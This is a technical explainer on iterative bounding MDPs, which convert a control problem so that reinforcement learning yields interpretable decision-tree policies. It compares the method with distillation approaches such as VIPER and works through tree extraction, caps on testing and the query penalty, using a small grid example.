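# Iterative bounding MDPs: building decision-tree policies with reinforcement learning

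## Decision-tree policies and the two ways to obtain them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act so as to collect reward. The trained agent is usually a neural network with thousands to millions of parameters, and nobody can tell by reading them what it will do in a given situation. A decision tree with a handful of threshold tests is easy to read but hard to train. Researchers have either fitted a tree to the behaviour of a network that already performs well or trained the tree on the task itself. Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021) took the second approach in *Iterative Bounding MDPs*. They introduced the iterative bounding Markov decision process (IBMDP), a reworked version of a control problem on which an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can learn a decision tree.

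### The terms of reinforcement learning

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical description of a control problem. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy assigns an action to each state.

Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, work with an MDP small enough to solve by hand. The state is the agent's position on a two-by-two grid, with coordinates x and y running from 0 to 2. Cells are labelled by their centres, so the lower-left cell is (0.5, 0.5) and the goal, at the lower right, is (1.5, 0.5). The agent can move right, left, up or down, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it was. Any action in the goal cell gives a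 reward of 1, and every other action gives 0. The goal is absorbing, so an agent that reaches it stays there and receives 1 at every step. Episodes start in each of the four cells with equal probability.

The return of a policy is the expected discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, an agent that starts in the goal collects 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. The best possible return is 99 from a cell one move away and 98.01 from the upper-left cell, which is two moves away. The best possible average over the four starting cells is about 99.0.

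The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Under the best policy for the grid, moving right from the lower-left cell has a Q-value of 99, while moving down, which wastes a step against the wall, has 98.01. An agent that knows the best policy's Q-function can act optimally by choosing the action with the largest value in each state. Q-learning estimates this function from experience. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards the target r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′). This target is bootstrapped, meaning it includes the algorithm's current estimate for the next state. A Deep Q-Network (DQN) keeps the estimates in a neural network instead of a table.

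Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly by running it, observing which actions turned out better than expected, and shifting its parameters to make those actions more probable. Actor-critic methods train a second model, the critic, alongside the policy, which is called the actor. The critic estimates V(s), the expected return from state s, and actions are judged against this estimate. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a popular actor-critic method that keeps each update small. Once the ratio of an action's new to old probability leaves the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, with ε typically 0.2, moving the probability further no longer improves PPO's objective.

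### Policies in the form of a tree

A decision-tree policy chooses actions by threshold tests. Each internal node compares one state feature with a number to select a branch, and each leaf holds an action. The tree's depth is the largest number of tests between the root and a leaf, and its node count includes both internal nodes and leaves. A full tree of depth d has 2^d leaves and 2^(d+1) − 1 nodes, so each extra level roughly doubles its size.

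On the grid, a tree with one test is optimal among policies of any form. It goes right if x ≤ 1 and down otherwise. The tree has depth 1 and three nodes. It reaches the goal in one move from the lower-left and upper-right cells and in two from the upper-left cell, which is as fast as possible. Testing y ≤ 1 with the same two actions works equally well. A tree of depth 0 is a single leaf, so it always takes the same action. The best such tree collects reward from only two of the four starting cells, including the goal, and its return is 49.75, about half the optimum.

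A person can understand a small tree as a whole and work out its action for any state by hand, a property known as simulatability. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) tested this in a user study in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*. Participants found discrete trees and decision lists more helpful as decision aids than a neural network, and worked more efficiently with them.

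Trees also lend themselves to formal verification, which means proving mathematically what a controller will do. A tree divides the state space into boxes and assigns one action to each, so many questions about its behaviour become linear inequalities that existing solvers can handle. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) examined a 31-node tree that had played a toy version of Pong perfectly in trials. Using a solver, they found a starting position from which it would lose, because the paddle oscillated when the ball was near the edge of the screen and could miss. They added one node at the top of the tree to force a safer action in that region, then used the solver to prove that the new controller never loses. Such a proof needs a model of the game's physics, which they had for the toy game but not for the Atari original.

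For Atari Pong they instead measured robustness, which is how far a state can shift before the policy's action changes. This took under three seconds per state for a tree of 769 nodes. A standard verification tool applied to a neural network took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the same five states and ran out of its one-hour limit on the fifth. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, caution against reading much into such gaps because the two kinds of check run on very different software. They also doubt that node count alone measures readability, since each decision follows a single path from root to leaf. Still, 769 nodes is far more than a person can keep in mind, so although software can verify large trees, human inspection needs small ones. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies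 for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that one can always list the rules that led a deep tree to an action, but a human cannot carry out the computation unaided.

### Why gradient descent does not work on a tree

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which computes how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each parameter, then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This doesn't work for a threshold test, because its output jumps between 0 and 1 at the threshold and is constant on either side. On the grid, the cell centres lie at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5, so moving the threshold from 1 to 1.1 changes no action, the return stays the same, and the gradient is zero. Moving the threshold past 1.5 switches the action in both right-hand cells at once. The choice of feature can't be adjusted gradually either, since nothing lies halfway between a test on x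 and a test on y. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, add that changing a single node can alter a very large part of the tree's predictions.

In supervised learning, where each example comes with its correct answer, greedy algorithms get round this. CART (Classification and Regression Trees), the classic one, looks for the split that best separates the labelled examples, divides them, and repeats the search on each part. In reinforcement learning, the agent isn't given the correct action, and the states it visits change whenever its policy does.

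### Distillation

Distillation creates the missing labels by first training an unrestricted expert, usually a neural network, and then fitting a tree to the expert's choices. The plain version uses only data recorded while the expert acts. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* why this goes wrong. If a copy of the expert errs with probability ε in the states that the expert visits, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps, because one wrong action may lead to states that the expert never visited and for which the copy has no training data. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects data in the states that the copy visits. It runs the current copy, records what the expert would have done in each state, adds this to all earlier data, and refits the copy.

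VIPER, which Bastani and his co-authors introduced in the 2018 paper, adapts DAgger to trees and is the usual standard of comparison for tree policies. It proceeds as follows:

1. Train an expert, for example a DQN, and keep both its policy and its Q-function.
2. Run the expert for a number of episodes and record each state with the expert's action. From the next round on, run the newest tree instead, but go on recording the expert's action.
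3. Add the new records to those of all earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training set from the whole collection, choosing each state with probability proportional to V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), where V and Q are the expert's.
5. Fit a tree to that training set with CART, and return to step 2.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that does best in cross-validation.

The weight in step 4 distinguishes VIPER from DAgger. It is the return the agent would lose by taking the worst possible action, so it is large in critical states and close to zero where the choice hardly matters. Agreement with the expert can be a very misleading measure of performance. Bastani and colleagues construct an MDP in which one policy matches the expert in all but one state and collects nothing, while another disagrees with it almost everywhere and collects nearly the maximum return. On Atari Pong, the weighting reduced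 the smallest tree with a perfect score from 7,967 nodes under DAgger to 769. The performance guarantee assumes a convex loss, which decision trees lack, so VIPER is a heuristic. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also reports that VIPER's trees, though much smaller than DAgger's, do not yet achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

A deeper problem is that distillation looks for the tree that best resembles the expert, which need not be the tree that collects the most reward. Topin and colleagues note that the resulting tree performs poorly when no tree approximates the expert well, and that it may grow large to reproduce unnecessary details of the expert's policy.

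In the grid's goal cell every action is optimal, so an expert that goes left there loses nothing. But that expert then uses three actions (right, down and left), and a tree of depth 1 has only two leaves, so it cannot reproduce them all. Kohler, Akrour and Preux found that Q-learning tends to produce exactly this expert when it breaks ties by taking the first action in the list. When ties were broken at random, imitation produced the optimal one-test tree more often, and VIPER found it almost every time. In principle, VIPER's weighting should help even with the first expert, because all four actions in the goal cell have the same true value and the weight there should be zero. But the weights come from learned estimates, which may still be wrong for actions the expert seldom tried. The problem is easy to fix on the grid, but on a larger problem nobody would know which of the expert's arbitrary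 choices were preventing imitation from finding the best tree.

### Direct learning

Direct learning searches for the tree with the highest return in the original problem, the base MDP, often with a penalty for size, instead of imitating the expert. Under this objective, the tree's action in the goal cell does not matter, and the one-test tree is clearly best. However, direct learning lacks the expert labels that made tree fitting easy.

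One response is to keep a greedy tree learner and update its targets during training. Vos and Verwer's Decision Tree Policy Optimization runs the current tree for 10,000 steps and uses a policy gradient to compute how the action probabilities in the visited states should shift. It then fits a new regression tree from scratch to the shifted probabilities and keeps it if the loss improves. A neural network serves as critic only during training, so it doesn't need to be interpretable.

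Another family of methods fixes the tree's shape in advance and trains it by gradients. Silva and colleagues replace the hard test with a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−α(β·x − φ))), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and combines all the features with weights β. A policy gradient can train such a "soft" tree. They then discretise it by keeping only one feature per node and one action per leaf, which can greatly reduce performance. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) avoid this conversion in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*. Their method, SYMPOL, uses hard tests throughout training, with a straight-through operator that passes gradients back through the rounding step even though rounding has no useful gradient. *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026) describes using PPO to train hard trees whose nodes test a weighted sum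 of several features, which makes them more expressive than single-feature trees. Kohler, Akrour and Preux see a drawback in fixed shapes because somebody must choose the shape beforehand. Too large a tree needs pruning, and too small a one may be unable to represent a good policy.

The IBMDP leaves the tree's shape open, because the agent chooses at each step whether to make another threshold test or act. Vos and Verwer set the approach aside, saying that it requires a complete specification of the MDP. Kohler, Akrour and Preux reject that as a misunderstanding, since an agent can learn in an IBMDP from interaction alone. They also say they know of no other work that trains trees of free shape to trade reward against readability. That claim is slightly overstated, because they count Vos and Verwer's algorithm among the fixed-shape methods, although it regrows its tree in every round and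 sets only a maximum number of leaves in advance. The IBMDP differs from other methods in making the construction of the tree part of the control problem.

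## Turning a control problem into one where the agent must ask before acting

In an IBMDP, each threshold test of a decision tree is an action. The agent starts each decision with only the overall limits on each state feature. It takes test actions to narrow those limits, then takes an action of the base MDP, which resets the limits for the next decision. Topin and colleagues build this problem by changing each component of the base MDP in turn.

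### States and actions

The construction works for any base MDP whose state is a list of numerical features, each with a lower and an upper limit. To keep the formulas short, Topin and colleagues rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1. With n features, a state of the IBMDP is a list of 3n numbers:

(f₁, …, fₙ, low₁, …, lowₙ, high₁, …, highₙ)

The first n numbers in an IBMDP state are the base state. The other 2n are the feature bounds, the lowest and highest values each feature can still have given the tests made so far. CartPole, a standard benchmark in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright, has four features: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Its IBMDP state has twelve numbers.

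The agent can take any base action or any information-gathering action. An information-gathering action is a pair ⟨c, v⟩, where c is a feature and v is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the threshold relative to the agent's current bounds on that feature. A v of 0 is the current lower bound, and 1 is the current upper bound.

### What a test does

A test first turns the relative number into an actual threshold by projecting it onto the current interval:

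threshold = v × (high − low) + low

It then compares the feature's true value with the threshold and tightens one bound:

- If the value is less than or equal to the threshold, the upper bound moves down to the threshold.
- If the value is greater than the threshold, the lower bound moves up to the threshold.

The base state and all the other bounds stay as they were, and the outcome involves no chance.

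Suppose a feature f has the value 0.6 and its bounds are 0 and 1. The action with v = 1/2 tests it against 0.5 × (1 − 0) + 0 = 0.5. Since 0.6 is greater, the bounds become 0.5 and 1. If the agent repeats the action, the threshold is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) + 0.5 = 0.75. Since 0.6 is less, the bounds become 0.5 and 0.75. In the tree, the first action is a node that tests whether f ≤ 0.5, and the second is a node on its "false" branch that tests whether f ≤ 0.75.

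Three later papers misprint either the bound update or the threshold formula. *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2023) swaps the bounds, so that a value above the threshold lowers the upper bound. In the example above, the first test would then leave the interval from 0 to 0.5, which doesn't contain 0.6. The error is only in the wording, because the paper's own illustration follows the correct rule. There, a feature with the value 0.23, tested against 0.5, ends up with an upper bound of 0.5. The same wording appears in *Optimal Interpretability-Performance Trade-off of Classification Trees with Black-Box Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The threshold formula in the 2026 paper by Kohler and colleagues omits the final "+ low". This makes no difference while the lower bound is 0, as it is in that paper's example, but in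 the example above it would make the second threshold 0.25, which is below the interval the agent has already established.

### Base actions, rewards and episodes

When the agent takes a base action, the base state changes with the same probabilities as in the original problem, and the agent receives the original reward. All the feature bounds reset to 0 and 1. This corresponds to acting at a leaf of the tree and returning to the root with a new state to classify. Each information-gathering action earns the query reward ζ, usually a small penalty such as −0.01, which discourages longer paths through the tree.

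Topin and colleagues use two discount factors. They discount future rewards by the base MDP's factor, γ_b, after a base action and by a separate factor, γ_w, which can be 1, after a test. A test takes no time in the base problem, so discounting it like a real step would make a policy look worse merely because it uses tests.

On the two-by-two grid, the optimal one-test tree has a return of 98.01 from the upper-left cell in the base MDP, and the same return in the IBMDP if ζ = 0 and γ_w = 1. If tests are also discounted at 0.99, its return in the IBMDP falls to 47.79, although the agent makes the same moves. This is because every second step is a test, which earns nothing but causes later rewards to be discounted more. Kohler and colleagues use a single discount factor in their 2023 and 2026 papers, so their IBMDP returns aren't directly comparable with returns in the base MDP. Topin and colleagues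 did not always set γ_w to 1 either. In PotholeWorld, a task they designed, the agent travels 50 units along a three-lane road with potholes and observes only its position. For two of their three algorithms on this task, they set ζ to 0 and both discount factors to 0.99, so tests lowered the return only by delaying later rewards.

An episode starts in a state drawn from the base MDP's starting distribution, with all bounds at their extremes. It ends only when a base action ends the base episode, so the definition allows an agent to keep testing forever.

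An IBMDP is itself an MDP because the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, so ordinary algorithms can solve it. But an agent that sees the whole state already knows the true feature values and has no reason to test them. To obtain a tree, the agent must choose actions using only the feature bounds, without seeing the base state.

### A run on the grid

Kohler and colleagues illustrate the IBMDP with a run on the grid. They keep the grid's original coordinates and list the bounds in pairs, so a full state is (x, y, low x, high x, low y, high y). They write each test with its actual threshold, so ⟨x, 1⟩ checks whether x ≤ 1. The policy is the one-test tree that goes right if x ≤ 1 and down otherwise, and the agent starts in the upper-left cell.

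| Step | Full state | Observation | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 1.5, 0, 2, 0, 2) | (0, 2, 0, 2) | test x ≤ 1 | ζ |
| 1 | (0.5, 1.5, 0, 1, 0, 2) | (0, 1, 0, 2) | right | 0 |
| 2 | (1.5, 1.5, 0, 2, 0, 2) | (0, 2, 0, 2) | test x ≤ 1 | ζ |
| 3 | (1.5, 1.5, 1, 2, 0, 2) | (1, 2, 0, 2) | down | 0 |
| 4 | (1.5, 0.5, 0, 2, 0, 2) | (0, 2, 0, 2) | test x ≤ 1 | ζ |
| 5 | (1.5, 0.5, 1, 2, 0, 2) | (1, 2, 0, 2) | down | 1 |

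At step 0 the agent doesn't know where it is on the grid. It tests x and learns that x is at most 1, so the upper bound on x drops from 2 to 1 while the agent stays in place. At step 1 it moves right to the upper-right cell, which erases what it had learned about x, so it has to test x again at step 2. This time x is greater than 1, so the lower bound rises to 1, and at step 3 the agent moves down into the goal.

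The agent gets no reward for arriving in the goal, because the grid rewards only actions taken there. It must first test x once more, and it collects its first reward of 1 at step 5. The goal is absorbing, so steps 4 and 5 then repeat indefinitely.

At steps 0, 2 and 4 the agent is in three different cells but has the same observation, so a policy that depends only on the observation must choose the same action each time, and that action is the root of the tree. Steps 3 and 5 also share an observation, so the agent moves down in both, which is optimal in either cell. If the agent could see the first two numbers of the full state, it would skip the tests and reach the goal in two steps.

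### Choosing the thresholds

Topin and colleagues describe two formats for the tests. In the discrete format, the designer picks a number p, and v can take the p evenly spaced values 1/(p + 1), 2/(p + 1), …, p/(p + 1). The values 0 and 1 are excluded because they would compare a feature with a bound the agent already has. With n features there are p × n tests, and the base actions must also be discrete. With p = 3, CartPole has 12 tests and two pushes, for 14 actions in all. In their 2026 paper, Kohler and colleagues instead use p for the number of features and q for the number of thresholds per feature.

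A small p does not limit the tree's precision, because the agent can test the same feature repeatedly, narrowing the interval each time, but the tree may need more nodes. With p = 1, the only available test cuts the current interval in half, so a threshold of 0.25 requires a node at 0.5 first, while with p = 3 a single test reaches it. For a binary feature, one test against 0.5 is enough to determine its value, so Topin and colleagues used p = 1 for PrereqWorld, a crafting task whose state records only which items are present.

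With two thresholds per feature (p = 2), every threshold lies at a fraction of the feature's range whose denominator is a power of 3, so the agent can never test the exact middle, however many tests it makes. On CartPole, whose features range symmetrically around 0, the middle is a natural place to decide between pushing left and pushing right. When Kohler and colleagues reran the CartPole experiments for their 2026 paper, they tried both two and three thresholds per feature, and the five best settings of their PPO variant all used three. This is consistent with the middle threshold being useful but doesn't prove it, since changing the number of thresholds also changes the number of actions.

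A larger p gives the agent more to search through. Each of the p × n tests has two outcomes, so M tests can produce up to (2pn)^M different sets of bounds, as Kohler and colleagues pointed out in 2023. For two tests in CartPole, that is 576 with p = 3 and 6,400 with p = 10. In PotholeWorld, p = 3 puts the first available thresholds at 12.5, 25 and 37.5 units along the road, and p = 10 puts one about every 4.5 units. Topin and colleagues report, without giving figures, that a PPO agent had difficulty learning a good policy with p = 10, even though the finer grid should make potholes easier to avoid, and they went back to 3. They did use p = 10 in PotholeWorld with a form of Q-learning that estimates values from the most similar past experiences instead of a neural network, so the largest workable p seems to depend on the learning algorithm.

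Coarse thresholds can also lower accuracy. In the 2023 classification experiments by Kohler and colleagues, which set p = 1, CART typically made finer splits and was more accurate because it picks its thresholds from the values in the data. Kohler and colleagues also proved that if p + 1 is prime, the agent can tell from the feature bounds alone how many tests it has made since its last base action. This fails with p = 3, because the bounds 0 and 0.25 can result from one test at 0.25 or from two successive halvings. Capping the tree's depth with p = 3 therefore requires counting the tests separately. Their 2026 paper lists the choice of candidate tests among the limitations of IBMDPs that they had not addressed.

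The second format lets v be any number from 0 to 1. It uses parameterised actions, which combine a discrete choice with continuous parameters for that choice (Wei, Wicke and Luke, 2018, *Hierarchical Approaches for Reinforcement Learning in Parameterized Action Space*). In an early example, the simulated robot soccer experiments in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Parameterized Action Space* (2015), the agent chooses a type of kick and the numbers that specify it. In an IBMDP, the agent chooses which feature to test and supplies one number, the threshold. CartPole then needs six actions instead of 14: four tests with one parameter each and two pushes with none.

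This format also allows continuous base actions. A robot arm with seven motors would have one base action with seven parameters. Because the policy sees only the feature bounds, it still gives the same seven numbers to every state that reaches a given leaf. The designer no longer has to pick p, but the agent must learn the threshold as a continuous quantity, and algorithms such as DQN, which compare a finite list of actions, cannot be applied without changes. Topin and colleagues set a value of p in every experiment, so they did not test this second format.

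### Limits on the features

Both formats need finite limits on every feature, because a relative threshold is undefined on an infinite interval. In CartPole, the track ends at ±2.4 and the pole's angle has a stated range of ±41.8 degrees, but both velocities are unbounded. Topin and colleagues therefore chose artificial limits for the IBMDP: ±2 for the cart's position and velocity, ±0.14 for the pole's angle (in radians, about 8 degrees) and ±1.4 for its angular velocity. Kohler and colleagues reused these limits in 2026.

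Topin and colleagues also tried limits of ±10 for all four features with PPO, and the resulting trees were deeper because wider limits make the available thresholds coarser. With p = 3 and limits of ±0.14, a single test can compare the angle with −0.07, 0 or 0.07. With limits of ±10, the first test offers only −5, 0 and 5, the second only multiples of 1.25, and the third only multiples of 0.3125. None of these except 0 lies within the ±0.14 range that matters, so a tree can't split that range anywhere else until its fourth test on the angle. The extra tests add nodes that don't help a reader understand the controller.

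Limits that are too tight cause a different problem. The artificial limits restrict where the tree can place its thresholds, but they do not restrict the state. The pole can lean at 0.2 radians without having fallen, since in the version of CartPole that Topin and colleagues describe, an episode ends at 15 degrees, or about 0.26 radians. A test against 0.07 still sends such a state down the correct branch, although the resulting bounds of 0.07 and 0.14 no longer contain the true angle. However, the tree cannot treat 0.2 differently from 0.15, because no threshold can lie above 0.14. It also cannot respond differently when the cart is beyond 2 and close to the end of the track.

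Choosing good limits thus takes some knowledge of where a competent controller will operate, before one exists. Continuous thresholds would ease the problem in principle, because with limits of ±10 a single test with v = 0.5035 compares the angle with 0.07. But the agent would have to choose v very precisely, because v = 0.51 already gives a threshold of 0.2.

### One traversal as one step

Topin and colleagues point out that the IBMDP can be read as a form of hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a high-level policy chooses among low-level policies and each of these runs until it finishes. The best-known version calls the low-level policies options. To the high-level policy, each option is a single action that can take a varying number of steps, and a problem with such actions is a semi-MDP. In this reading, the IBMDP is the detailed problem and the base MDP is the semi-MDP above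 it. Each traversal of the tree from root to leaf is one step of the base problem, however many tests it includes, so the six steps in the table above are three steps on the grid. Unlike an ordinary option, which changes the world as it runs, a traversal changes nothing in the base problem until its last action.

The paper uses the same reading to divide the learner into two agents. A tree agent chooses the tests and decides when to stop, and a leaf agent then picks the base action. A traversal is a complete episode for the tree agent but a single transition for the leaf agent. The paper's changes to the standard learning algorithms are based on this division.

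Wrapping the problem also makes episodes longer. A CartPole episode lasts at most 200 pushes, but an agent that makes two tests before each push needs 600 actions for a full episode. If training is limited to a fixed number of IBMDP steps, this agent gets only a third as much experience of the pole as one that acts directly.

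## From a trained policy to a tree, and what sets the tree's size

The IBMDP makes episodes longer, but if the agent has learned to act on the feature bounds alone, a short recursive procedure converts its policy into a decision tree that makes the same choice in every state. The user can then discard the policy network. Distillation, by contrast, produces a tree that only approximates the original network. Topin and colleagues call their whole method, from building the IBMDP to extracting the tree, CUSTARD, which stands for "Constrain Underlying Solution to a Tree; Apply RL to Domain".

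### Which policies are trees

In a decision tree, an internal node always makes the same test and a leaf always gives the same action. Kohler and colleagues (2023) derive three conditions from this: the policy must depend only on the feature bounds, ignore everything the agent observed earlier, and be deterministic. Topin and colleagues state only the first, but their extraction procedure assumes the other two because it looks up a single action for each set of bounds.

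A policy that also sees the base state can fail to be a tree even if it makes tests. Suppose an agent on the two-by-two grid tests x ≤ 1, finds it true, and then goes right from the lower cell and down from the upper one. The bounds are (0, 1, 0, 2) in both cases, so the leaf for those bounds would need two actions. The choice between them depends on y, which the agent read from the base state without testing it. If the policy is a neural network, its choice of action within a leaf can be an arbitrarily complicated function of the state, so a policy that makes one test per decision could still be as opaque as an ordinary network.

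Memory causes a similar problem. After testing x ≤ 1 in the upper-left cell and moving right, an agent with a memory can move down without another test, because it can work out from memory that it is now in the right-hand column. At the root bounds (0, 2, 0, 2) it would sometimes test and sometimes act, depending on its previous decision. A tree cannot do this because it starts every decision at the root with no record of the previous decision. Researchers call a policy that uses only the current observation memoryless, or reactive.

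If a policy tests x half the time and y the other half, one node of the tree has two different subtrees. Kohler and colleagues noted in 2026 that such a stochastic decision tree may perform well, but that interpreting it is an open problem. This matters in practice because PPO and other policy-gradient methods learn action probabilities. The usual remedy is to take the most probable action for each set of bounds before extracting the tree. This can change the return, because the randomness may have contributed to the policy's performance.

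Under the three conditions, every tree that has no redundant tests and uses only the available thresholds still corresponds to a policy the agent could learn. In such a tree, a node's bounds are strictly narrower than those of its ancestors and do not overlap with those on other branches. No two nodes share the same bounds, so a memoryless policy can choose an action for each node separately.

### Extracting the tree

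The extraction procedure of Topin and colleagues starts with the root bounds and works as follows:

1. Look up the policy's action for the current bounds.
2. If it is a base action, return a leaf with that action.
3. If it is a test, convert the relative threshold into an actual one.
4. Make two copies of the bounds. In one, lower the tested feature's upper bound to the threshold. In the other, raise its lower bound to the threshold.
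5. Apply the whole procedure to each copy, and return an internal node with the two results as its branches.

The procedure runs three times for the grid policy traced in the previous section. At (0, 2, 0, 2) the policy tests x ≤ 1, so the procedure creates an internal node and the two copies (0, 1, 0, 2) and (1, 2, 0, 2). At (0, 1, 0, 2) the policy goes right, which gives the "true" leaf. At (1, 2, 0, 2) it goes down, which gives the "false" leaf. The result is the optimal three-node tree.

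Each run of the procedure produces one node and needs one lookup. It uses no states, rewards or simulator, so it can run at any point in training. Kohler and colleagues, in their 2026 experiments on CartPole, extracted a tree at regular intervals and scored it over 100 episodes of the original problem, so the score does not include ζ.

Because the procedure follows both outcomes of every test, it also builds branches that no state can reach. If the agent on the grid first tested x ≤ 1.5, all four cells would pass, since their centres lie at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5. The procedure would still build a "false" branch for x between 1.5 and 2. The agent never has those bounds during training, so the network's choice of action there is arbitrary. The branch does not affect the return, but it adds nodes, and a reader cannot tell from the tree alone that they are meaningless.

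### Policies that never stop testing

The procedure ends only if every branch reaches a base action. If the policy tests x ≤ 1 at the root and repeats that test at (0, 1, 0, 2), the bounds stay the same and the procedure calls itself on the same input forever. With the relative thresholds of the original IBMDP, an agent that always tests the middle of the interval gets narrower bounds each time (0 to 1, 0 to 0.5, 0 to 0.25, and so on). The extracted tree then grows without limit, and checking for repeated bounds would not detect the problem. One endless branch is enough to keep the procedure from finishing, even if no state reaches that branch, so a policy could control the system well and still not yield a finished tree.

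The most direct solution is to cap the number of consecutive tests. Topin and colleagues suggest removing tests from the available actions once the agent has made a given number of them since its last base action. In 2023, Kohler and colleagues applied the same rule by forcing a base action after M tests. Every branch then ends after at most M tests, so the tree has at most 2^(M+1) − 1 nodes.

In 2026, Kohler and colleagues avoided removing actions, because the standard definition of an MDP makes every action available in every state. On CartPole, they tried two alternatives, either giving a reward of −1 for each test beyond the limit or ending the episode when the agent exceeds it. Both discourage long branches but do not rule them out, so neither guarantees that extraction will finish.

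Ending the episode when the agent exceeds the limit also works only if continuing would give the agent more reward than stopping. In CartPole, each time step with the pole upright earns a reward, so ending early loses reward. In PrereqWorld, the crafting task, every action gives a reward of −1 except the one that makes the goal item, so an agent could avoid all further penalties by deliberately exceeding the limit.

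All these rules depend on how many tests the agent has made, so this number has to be part of the state. Otherwise the next state or reward would depend on something outside the state, and the problem would no longer be an MDP. An extra counter solves this, but if p + 1 is prime, where p is the number of thresholds per feature, the bounds already contain the count. The proof that Kohler and colleagues gave in 2023 takes a single feature with a range of width 1. Each test keeps a fraction h/(p + 1) of the current interval, where h is a whole number from 1 to p. After n tests the width is therefore

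h₁ × h₂ × … × hₙ / (p + 1)ⁿ

Suppose that i tests and a larger number j of tests could give the same width. Multiplying both sides by (p + 1)^j gives

(p + 1)^(j−i) × h₁ × … × hᵢ = h′₁ × … × h′ⱼ

The left side is divisible by p + 1. The right side is not, because p + 1 is prime and the right side is a product of smaller numbers, so the two sides cannot be equal. The published proof puts the factor (p + 1)^(j−i) on the wrong side of the equation, but the argument still holds. The width therefore determines the number of tests, and with several features the agent adds up the counts.

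The result covers p = 1, 2 and 10, but not p = 3, which Topin and colleagues used for CartPole with DQN and PPO. It also holds only for relative thresholds. With fixed thresholds, as in the grid example, repeating a test leaves the bounds unchanged, so they don't show that the test was repeated.

### What the query reward charges for

A cap limits the longest branch, while the query reward ζ puts a price on every test. With the two discount factors of Topin and colleagues, and with tests undiscounted (γ_w = 1), a tree's return in the IBMDP is

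return in the base MDP + ζ × N

Here N is the expected discounted number of tests, which is the expected value of d(s₀) + γ_b d(s₁) + γ_b² d(s₂) + …, where d(s) is the number of tests the tree applies to state s and s₀, s₁, s₂, … are the base states the agent visits. The penalty depends on the path lengths for the states the agent visits, not on the number of nodes in the tree.

The difference can be large on the grid. The returns from here on are calculated from the grid's rules, not taken from the papers. The calculations keep the grid's rewards and starting cells, as the appendix of the 2026 paper does, and use a discount factor of 0.99 for base actions.

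Suppose we add a redundant test of y ≤ 1 to one side of the one-test tree, without changing any move. If the test is on the left, the agent makes it at most once, because its next move takes it to the right-hand column, and N rises from 100 to 100.5. If the test is on the right, the agent repeats it at every step in the goal, and N rises to 199.5. Both trees have five nodes, a depth of 2 and the same return in the base MDP, but with ζ = −0.01 the penalty is 1.005 for the left-hand test and 1.995 for the right-hand one.

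Topin and colleagues write that when several trees are optimal in the base MDP, the best IBMDP policy corresponds to the one with the lowest average leaf height. This is correct only if the average weights each leaf by how often the agent reaches it, with later visits discounted. Rarely visited parts of the tree can therefore grow while barely lowering the return. In 2023, Kohler and colleagues distinguished two kinds of readable tree, one with short paths from root to leaf and one that is small overall. ζ encourages the short paths someone needs to follow a single decision, but only indirectly encourages the small tree an engineer needs to inspect the whole controller.

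### Whether a low query reward preserves the optimum

Topin and colleagues describe ζ as a small penalty and claim that for a "sufficiently low" ζ, the optimal solution of the IBMDP includes the optimal solution of the base MDP. This is trivially true for an agent that sees the full state, because it needs no tests and simply follows the best base policy.

For an agent that sees only the bounds, the claim fails if "low" means strongly negative. On the grid with undiscounted tests, the one-test tree has a return of about 99.0 + 100ζ. A single leaf that always moves down makes no tests, so its return is 49.75 for any ζ. The one-test tree is better only while ζ is above about −0.49. At ζ = −1 its return is about −1, so the best tree is the single leaf, which collects half of the possible reward in the base MDP. Kohler and colleagues (2026) note that a ζ far below the base rewards leads to shallow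 trees.

The claim is correct if "low" means close to zero. Among a finite set of trees, let J* be the highest return in the base MDP, J′ the next-highest return, and N* the discounted number of tests made by a tree that achieves J*. If the penalty per test is smaller than (J* − J′)/N*, a tree with a lower base return cannot score higher overall by using fewer tests. A capped IBMDP with discrete thresholds has a finite set of trees, so such a penalty always exists. The highest-scoring tree then has the best base return in the set, though this may be below the base optimum if no tree in the set can represent an optimal policy.

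The penalty ζ also has to be negative. At ζ = 0 with undiscounted tests, every tree that makes the right moves has the same return, however many redundant tests it contains. With a positive ζ, a policy could earn unlimited return by testing forever. The usable range on the grid therefore runs from about −0.49 to just below 0. Topin and colleagues used −0.01 in most of their experiments, which is well inside this range. At that value, the one-test tree has a return of about 98.0.

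### Using one discount factor for everything

When tests are discounted like base actions, an uninformative test lowers the agent's return even if ζ is zero. If the agent could collect a return of V from some point on, making such a test first changes the return to ζ + γV, a loss of (1 − γ)V − ζ. With γ = 0.99, the loss is 0.01V − ζ. The loss grows with V, so a test lowers the return more in a good state than in a poor one.

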